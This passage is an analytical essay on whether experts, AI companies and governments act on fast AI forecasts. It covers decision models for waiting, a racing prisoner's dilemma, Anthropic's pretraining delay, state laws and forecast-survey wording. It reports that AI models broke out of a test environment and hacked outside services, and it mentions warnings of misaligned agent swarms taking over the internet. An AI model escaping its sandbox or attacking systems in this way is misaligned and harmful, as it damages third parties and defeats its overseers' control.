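Waiting is better in the second case because it saves her from a mistake she would otherwise have a 30% chance of making. That advantage disappears if the delay makes her work much less valuable. If she needs several years to become useful, a year's delay might reduce the value of her work from 10 to 7. Even with perfect information, she would then expect to gain only 0.7 × (7 − 6) = 0.7 from waiting, so she should move now.

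So it matters how much she would learn by waiting. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should narrow the uncertainty on average, but could easily widen it. If AI seems to be progressing more slowly than expected, the remaining probability spreads over many later years. Ord thinks the uncertainty probably won't be resolved until "the events are upon us". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) expects the answers to come too late. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

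Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that waiting does bring some information. A group of full-time forecasters changed their minds within three months because of new evidence, METR's estimate. But if they are right, it gave them only about a year's warning. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there may be even less time. He gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

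Many useful preparations take a long time. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can wait for visible job losses before paying out extra support to workers, but they point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs first need years of legislative and administrative work. A government that starts this work only after the layoffs won't have the programmes ready when workers need them. It could instead build the system now and decide later how much to spend, which keeps most of the option value and avoids most of the delay.

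Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies a similar idea to the company's own research. It treats a wide range of dates for AGI as plausible, including some before 2030. It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if AGI came soon, even if another ten years of research could produce a better one.

### Extra weight on early arrival

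The three-plan example assumes a benefit of 10 is worth the same whether AI comes early or late. Many people who work on AI safety reject that assumption. They argue that if AI comes early, few people will have prepared for it, so each person's work will matter more. It is also easier to plan for AI that today's companies build with today's methods than for whatever exists in 2045.

If work is w times as valuable when AI comes early, a planner should use a weighted chance instead of p:

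weighted chance = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p).

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress by 2030 an average chance of 14%. At 14%, with equal weights, the long-term plan is clearly best, with a value of 8.6, and someone with that forecast would be right to ignore early arrival altogether. If early work counts three times as much, the weighted chance is 33%, and the mixed plan is narrowly best. The emergency plan is then best for forecasts of about 44% or higher, instead of 70%.

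A post on the blog Multiplier applies this reasoning to a master's degree in public policy. The student would spend 2027 and 2028 at university and then be 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which the degree would make no difference. Based on a conversation with Greenblatt, the post assumes that 15% of what matters in decisions about AI will be settled before 2029 and 45% from 2029 through 2036. She would therefore lose 15 points by studying and later gain 40% of 45, or 18, so she should take the degree. But the post then counts work before 2029 three times as heavily, which raises the loss to 45 points, so she should go straight into a job.

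The threefold weight may be quite wrong, but any weight above 1.2 (18 ÷ 15) would reverse the decision. This student is so close to the threshold that a small change in her assumptions could change her decision, whereas the planner with three plans could nearly double her forecast without changing hers.

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question the extra weight in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time would let people working on the problem raise money, train researchers and understand it better. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight years, which could cancel out a threefold weight.

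They also roughly estimate that, if people kept control of AI, the future would be 30–50% better with automation by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers may well achieve the larger reduction, because they can start immediately. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For work on improving a future without a takeover, they favour focusing on timelines of ten years or more.

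Two people with the same forecast can therefore be right to act at different times. The extra weight is also easy to abuse. Sarma and colleagues note that a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution if nobody considers the precaution's downsides, and some downsides, such as research that never happens, are hard to see.

### Hedging or inertia

Hedging can't justify every expert's calm. Someone who hedges does at least one thing she wouldn't do if she were sure AI would come late. If an expert gives early arrival a 50% chance, but her savings, research and advice are the same as those of a colleague who expects nothing before 2060, she is following the long-term plan rather than a mixed one. At 50%, that plan is worth 5 when she could have had 7. Uncertainty about the date doesn't justify her choice, though she may have other good reasons for it, for example that nothing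 she could do would help.

It is harder to judge someone who makes a small hedge and never changes it. Her plan may be robust, or she may have stopped thinking about it. She can find out by writing down in advance which forecast would change the plan. For example, a doctoral student might write that she will leave for a policy job if she comes to believe there is a 70% chance of fully automated AI research before she graduates. If her forecast later passes 70% and she stays, she is underreacting by her own standard unless she can explain what else has changed, such as the value of the degree or the jobs on offer.

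People can easily move their threshold for reconsidering if they haven't written it down. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional exams and surpassed tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy much. They therefore advise against committing to automatic responses, since it is hard to know beforehand what a milestone will mean. They still recommend clear triggers for reconsidering, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automation of more than half of AI research.

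The trigger also has to come early enough. If a step takes three years, someone who waits until AI has automated most research will probably be too late, so she needs to act on a forecast of that event, even though it may be wrong. Some people can reasonably write that no forecast would change their plan. A hospital should secure its patient records against hackers whether it gives early arrival a 5% or 95% chance, because the security repairs are worth their cost either way.

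## Competition and institutions keep believers from acting

An AI company that slows down may achieve nothing if its rivals keep going, so its managers could believe a forecast of rapid progress, find it frightening and still carry on as before. Some other precautions work regardless of what competitors do. A hospital that secures its patient records, for example, is safer even if other hospitals don't. If competition is the obstacle, more vivid warnings won't help much, because the people who hear them are already convinced.

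Some people at the leading companies do seem convinced. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes Leo Gao, a technical employee at OpenAI, who compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people must coordinate to slow it down. In September, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once someone grasps the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*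 (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own.

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Like the economists who signed *We Must Act Now*, the employees wanted someone more powerful to act. An engineer who resigns in protest loses her salary, and her employer can hire someone else.

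### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to pause or race. The table shows how one of them scores the four possible outcomes, with its fear of an accident already counted. The other company's scores are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

1. If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing.
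2. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing.
3. Racing is better by one point in both cases, so both companies race and each gets 1, although they could have had 3 each.

Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Neither company has misunderstood anything, and each would be worse off if it alone did the responsible thing.

A change in the company's AI timeline doesn't help. Suppose the table applies if progress is rapid, and that slow progress makes the race an ordinary contest for customers, in which racing is better than pausing by half a point whatever the rival does. If p is the company's probability of rapid progress, its average gain from racing is

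p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5.

This comes to 0.55 at a probability of 10% and 0.95 at 90%. The gain is positive at every probability, so the company always races, and it gains more from racing the more strongly it believes in rapid progress. But if slow progress is harmless, a stronger belief also makes the company want an agreement more, because each side loses the two points from racing only when progress is rapid. A chief executive can therefore call for a slowdown and keep building without contradicting himself.

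A binding agreement can make pausing the better choice for both companies. Suppose both accept a penalty of 2 for racing. A company that races while its rival pauses now gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by pausing. If the rival races, a company that also races gets 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than the 0 it would get by pausing. So both companies pause, and each gets 3. Any penalty above 1 is enough if cheating is always detected. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the penalty has to be more than 2.

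So an agreement needs inspectors as well as penalties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which he considers the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step alone. His second step is common limits on progress among companies in democratic countries, though he says some of these would be legally difficult without government support. His third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Even the second step is hard. Altman has taken OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals discussed in the industry, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that the company will soon discover how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

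Companies that compete over many generations of models might pause without a formal agreement. Suppose each company pauses until the other cheats by racing, then races in every later round. If each round has a one in two chance of being followed by another, pausing is worth 6 on average, because each company gets 3 a round for an average of two rounds. Cheating is worth 5, with 4 in the round when the company cheats and an average of 1 in total afterwards. If the chance of another round is only one in four, pausing is worth 4 and cheating about 4.3. Pausing is worth more than cheating only when the chance of another round is above one in three.

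A company that expects the next model or two to decide the race therefore has less reason to cooperate than one that expects to compete for decades. In this version of the game, belief in rapid progress affects behaviour by making restraint harder.

### When one company might pause anyway

These results depend on the order of the four scores. A company might be so afraid that both companies would cut corners in a race that it scores racing together at −5 instead of 1. If it then expects its rival to race, it does better to pause and score 0. A company that keeps racing must think the danger is smaller than that, or doubt that its own pause would reduce it.

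In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic with a version of the second argument. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone and letting a rival lead would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. A much more pessimistic company, with estimates of 40% and 20%, would face the same drop and so would also keep going.

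Every company can believe it is the most careful. If OpenAI used the same figures as Anthropic with the names swapped, at least one company would be wrong, and both would race. An outsider would want to know why Anthropic gives itself the extra 20 points, and would learn little about that from how worried its managers are.

Countries face a similar choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American models and would have worse models and algorithms to steal. In the game, this raises the score for pausing alone. If that score rises above 1, a country that expects its rival to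 race should still pause.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to improve alignment.

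On 30 November Amodei announced two measures that Anthropic was taking without waiting for anyone else. It had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable AI. Amodei describes this second measure as an experiment.

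Forecasters have estimated how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project in which the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues during the six weeks. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a much stronger measure, a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

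| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
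| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power | Intelligence explosion | 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

A 14-day wait can cause a delay of more than 14 days because it applies again to each new AI model. It doesn't add the full 14 days each time, since researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates aren't independent, because they all come from the AI Futures Project or its forecasting model. If that forecasting model exaggerates how fast AI will improve itself, the whole table may be wrong. But Anthropic's measures would have to be roughly ten times as effective as Gould and Bostock estimate to produce even the shorter of the delays Amodei hoped for.

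### A costly signal or a small step?

An action is better evidence of belief than an essay if it requires a sacrifice that someone without the belief wouldn't make. Amodei presents Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model as a competitive sacrifice. He says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks could use up a good part of a lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to other projects, including alignment. Amodei has said the delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

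The pause may not have set Anthropic back so much. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third, Jacob Young, replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. That makes an outright lie risky, but an employee would have little to expose if the pause was real and merely convenient.

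Anthropic's position in the race matters too. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei first called for pacing, his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down, and warnings about powerful AI can also advertise the people who build it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Shares in their second week of trading can move for many reasons, but investors showed no sign of believing that he had given up the company's lead.

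Critics who accept that Amodei is sincere still find the measures far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thinks it was closer to 85. He imagines six more generations of Claude models once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if each 14-day wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

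The two readings are compatible because what a company gives up (c) and how much that reduces the danger (r) are separate terms in calculating whether a measure is worthwhile. Anthropic could give up several weeks of its lead, a high c, and postpone the danger by only a few days, a low r. A sincere company in the two-company game might likewise slow down as far as it can without losing its place.

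Amodei would object that this puts r too low, because it counts only the direct delay. He hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the game, a company would then lose something by racing while its rival behaves well. If competitors also adopt waiting periods, Anthropic's 14-day wait will have achieved more than the table shows.

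Lifland's group supports the waiting period but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing. So even people who think Anthropic has done far too little don't recommend that the US stop permanently regardless of what China does.

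### OpenAI's date for an automated researcher

OpenAI has also issued warnings while continuing to build AI. By August it had resumed some of the training it paused after the July hack, but its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei fears that a swarm could become capable of taking over the internet between about March and September 2027, a period that ends about six months before OpenAI's target date.

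OpenAI defends the goal by arguing that an automated researcher, working under human supervision, could also do alignment research and build defences against dangerous AI. It adds that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. Someone could believe all of this and still want to delay the target date, for example if supervision turned out to be harder than automation. But a company that has published its target would find it awkward to admit wanting a delay while its rivals are hurrying towards the same goal.

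On the day Amodei announced his delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while also calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). OpenAI has also said that technical work inside individual companies "will not be enough", and that the industry needs shared standards on when development should slow or stop. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would talk this way if it believed the forecast, but a company that didn't believe it could say the same without risk, knowing that a general agreement was unlikely. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks that for people to stay in charge of their civilisation "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause" (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*,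 2026).

### Deadlines in Washington and the states

Governments can write the binding agreement that companies can't write for themselves, but they are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politicians to Treebeard, the giant walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He notes that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies in about four years.

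The quickest recent measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

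State laws can compel developers to act, but they have taken longer. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, but these don't begin until 2028.

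We can't judge whether this is fast enough without knowing which forecast officials accept, and few have named one. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but that doesn't mean he believes it. We can't infer officials' views from the Accord's title either, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

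The dates that company leaders have given to the public are a possible substitute:

| Date | Measure or forecast |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect |
| 31 December 2026 | Accord deadline for safety teams and outside auditors |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's law takes effect, as does Illinois's at about the same time |
| 31 January 2027 | Accord deadline for minimum standards |
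| March–September 2027 | Amodei's period for a swarm that could take over the internet |
| 2028 | Yearly audits begin in Illinois |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |

Most of the measures start before the dangers that Amodei describes, but the Illinois audits will begin about a year and a half after the governor signed the law, when the period Amodei gives will be over. If Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is right, even those audits come early, and legislators would have time to correct the law after a few years of practice.

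Even a measure that starts on time can do too little. The three state laws require companies to disclose what they are doing, but none of the requirements described here limits how fast they do it. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the law covers. That may be enough to make companies file reports, but if a government used a fine of that size to enforce a pause, a company that expected to gain billions by racing would pay it and continue.

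Disclosure could help indirectly, because a pause won't hold if nobody can verify it. Auditors and incident reports make it more likely that a company breaking an agreement will be caught, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter violations. Disclosure laws are therefore a reasonable beginning if officials are preparing for such an agreement. But officials who expect the swarm of AIs Amodei describes in 2027 and have no agreement in view are underreacting by their own standard, unless they think any stronger measure would do more harm than good.

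### When code-breaking stopped being hypothetical

Companies and governments moved faster when the threat was to encryption. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in common use. Thirty years later, the US standards agency published new encryption methods designed to resist such an attack, and organisations have gradually been switching to them.

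On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, but both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. They had told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch, The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

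No company had to persuade its rivals to act, so this case doesn't show that people act once a danger becomes vivid. Like the hospital, a company that replaces its encryption protects its own data even if every competitor keeps the old kind. The new methods already existed and the companies had planned to adopt them anyway, so they only had to move faster.

The discovery was also new evidence, so even someone unaffected by emotion would have responded to it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will break its old encryption before the planned switch, at a loss of 1,000. Hurrying would cost 60 and prevent 90% of the loss. That makes hurrying worth 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 45, which is less than it costs, so the company should keep to its schedule. If the discovery raises the chance to 20%, hurrying is worth 180 and the company should start at once. The old warnings were mainly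 about quantum computers, which many people thought were years away, so a weakness that an AI model has found on ordinary computers is a different reason to worry.

The new standards had been available for two years before the companies hurried, so a ready remedy can't explain the timing by itself. The discovery clearly made a difference, but we can't tell from this one case whether it worked by making the danger vivid or more probable, or whether it would have had any effect without a remedy available. Comparing the case with the AI race doesn't settle this, because AI companies have no remedy that one of them can use alone. Altman felt the July hack "viscerally", and a partial pause and a call for everyone to slow down followed.

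Banks and hospitals may provide a better comparison over the next year. They can use the same new standards, but they have only read about the weaknesses, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI found them in their own tests. If banks and hospitals with similar budgets and equally sensitive data hurry as much as the two labs, seeing the discovery first-hand probably wasn't what made the labs hurry.

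## Do experts hold the fast forecasts they give?

Experts who ignore a forecast are underreacting only if they believe it. Many executives and engineers at AI companies say they expect rapid progress, but most other experts expect slower progress. Some may not have a settled view, since a small change in a survey question can produce a very different answer.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, surveyed every month by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that collects and scores predictions. The panel includes much-cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. For many questions, experts give a middle estimate, a low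 one that they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their answers in writing.

In the first three surveys, conducted in 2025, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those made by leaders of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while some industry leaders expected overall unemployment of at least 10–20%.

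The experts disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. This disagreement accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. An expert's field makes little difference, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers.

The panel still expected fairly slow progress in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying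 by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Someone who keeps her job and her pension plan may be acting sensibly given that forecast. She still has some reason to prepare, because the panel's experts and superforecasters also thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

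### What the 23% measures

In their first published results, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror a rapid AI progress scenario by 2030, and a 28% chance that it would most closely mirror a slow one. People who repeat the 23% as the chance that the rapid scenario will come true make two mistakes.

The first limitation is that the panel had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option for "none of these". An expert who expects AI to stall has to choose slow, and one who expects AI to improve enough to beat people at most things, but not to write prize-winning novels, may choose rapid as the closest match. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also divided 100% between three scenarios, so their 14% for rapid progress has the same limitation.

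The second mistake is to treat the 23%, a predicted share of votes, as a probability. The Institute asked experts what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to an election, in which a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

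Three experts could all answer 23% and believe quite different things:

1. One is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. She gives no chance to a world that most of the panel would call rapid.
2. Another sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that 90% of the panel calls it rapid. Otherwise she expects about 6% to do so. Her average is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 23.
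3. A third sees a 40% chance that 55% of the panel calls progress rapid, and otherwise expects almost nobody to. Her average is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 1.7 = 23.

If an expert's answer of 23% is the average vote share she expects for "rapid", her chance that at least half the panel will choose it could be anywhere from zero to 46%. It can't be higher, because a 46% chance of a 50% share is already enough to bring the average to 23%. If she instead gave the single most likely vote share, we can infer even less from her answer.

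The post's author also objected that the slow scenario describes a good deal of progress, including robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Because this is the lowest option, respondents might treat it as the least that could happen and shift all their answers towards faster progress. One of the survey's researchers replied that other people had the opposite complaint, and that some panel members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The researcher defended asking about votes on the grounds that nobody can check objectively which scenario has happened. A later vote lets the Institute score the forecasts and reward accurate forecasters.

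The researcher accepted that the results needed the words "best matching". By early December 2025 the Institute had reworded the finding to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. In its 2026 question about AGI, the Institute avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

The correction matters for anyone who accuses these experts of underreacting, because the 23% can't be used as p in the inequality p × L × r > c. A critic who uses it may blame an expert for ignoring a risk she never thought was that high, or excuse one who thinks it is twice as high.

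### Expecting 2030 to look like 2026

A later survey suggests that few people expect dramatic change soon. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public in spring 2026. About 80% of each group expected the world to have changed little by the end of 2030.

The 80% can be consistent with the scenario answers, even though the economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at more than 60%. The 80% is a share of people, while the scenario answers are averages of the probabilities people gave. If everyone on a panel gave a transformed world a 23% chance and then had to say which world they expected, they could all choose the familiar one.

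The scenarios also cover only AI's abilities, so AI could handle week-long programming jobs in 2030 while most streets, schools and offices looked much as they do now. Even at the 3.3% annual growth the economists forecast for rapid progress, the economy would be only about 4.5% larger after five years than at 2.4% growth, a difference few people would notice by looking around.

The panel's forecasts for 2040 are also consistent with most of the visible change coming after 2030. In spring 2026, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, the survey's "technology of the century" scenario. They gave another 35% chance that it will matter more, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans.

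The answers would be hard to reconcile if the same person expected very capable AI and fast adoption by firms, but still thought 2030 would look like 2026. To find such people, researchers would need each respondent's answers to all three questions, not just group averages.

A different survey gives some reason to suspect they exist. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI will be able to do eight kinds of mental work, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will replace workers or help them, and how long displaced workers will take to find a job. When the researchers put the median answers into their economic model, the result was close to their "substantial" scenario, in which AI adds about 8% to GDP by 2030 and employment in office and professional work is 4% lower.

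So people may give answers that add up to a bigger change than they would predict if asked about the world as a whole. But this is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the five medians may not match any one person's answers, the model rather than the respondents combined them, and a country with 8% more output could still look a lot like the one people know.

### One risk, two numbers

Some forecasts depend so much on how the question is worded that it is hard to tell what the forecaster believes. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on the risk of human extinction by 2100. When researchers asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked people to complete "1 in X" and gave examples of other risks, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

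The examples probably explain some of the difference. Someone who has just read the odds of a lightning strike has a reason to think of odds in the millions, while someone filling in a percentage may see 1% as the smallest acceptable answer. People may not have believed either number before they were asked.

The difference would change what the person ought to do. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1,000,000 and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. The precaution is worth 5,000 at a probability of 5%, but less than 0.01 at 1 in 15 million. If a respondent wrote 5% and then did nothing, a critic would accuse her of underreacting badly, but might have praised her good sense if she had received the other form.

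The researcher who replied to the forum post thinks this case mainly reflects the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, and it would be a mistake to apply it directly to the panel's forecasts. A forecast of 23% can't be too low by a factor of more than about four. But wording can also affect forecasts that aren't tiny. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, mentioned in the post, the median date for human-level AI differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about "tasks" or "occupations". The LEAP researcher replied that people can reasonably see these as different. An occupation does involve more than a list of tasks, but 69 years is a large gap to attribute to that difference.

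Researchers can check whether a forecast is a stable belief by asking the same person in both formats, showing her where her answers conflict and letting her choose between them. If she settles on 5% and repeats it a month later, a critic can fairly ask what she is doing about it. Researchers can also check whether her answers to different questions are consistent. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on specific tests. We would expect this pattern from people who mean what they say, though general enthusiasm for AI could also produce it.

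### Are company leaders' forecasts advertising?

Leaders of AI companies give the fastest forecasts, and they have obvious reasons to exaggerate. Investors will pay more for a share of a company that is about to build a machine as capable as a Nobel laureate, and talented engineers would rather work there than at a company making ordinary office software. Leaders who give such forecasts but plan for ordinary growth may not believe what they say, in which case they are not underreacting.

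The usual reply is that these companies and their backers are risking a lot of money. Private investors put about $130 billion into AI in 2024, and the median LEAP expert expected the yearly figure to double by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* puts the experts' forecast for very large data centres at 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. A company that builds data centres for customers it doesn't expect to have will lose money, even if the publicity works.

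Spending on this scale shows that someone takes rapid progress seriously, but not that they think it is likely. Suppose a $10 stake in an AI company will be worth $100 if progress is rapid and $5 if it isn't. An investor should buy it if she thinks the chance of rapid progress is more than about 5%, because the stake is then worth more than $10 on average. She could sensibly invest while thinking the chief executive's forecast is almost certainly wrong. The executive is also spending mostly other people's money. Interest rates may be a better measure of belief, because they reflect the decisions of many people who have nothing to gain from promoting AI.

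Staff who answer surveys have less reason to promote their companies than their bosses do, and the industry members of LEAP gave forecasts much like those of the other panelists. This could mean that leaders exaggerate in public. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for five of the leading AI companies, so the panel is weak evidence of what people inside the leading companies privately expect.

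Company leaders' forecasts can be good advertising and also be accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that when they predicted something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well.

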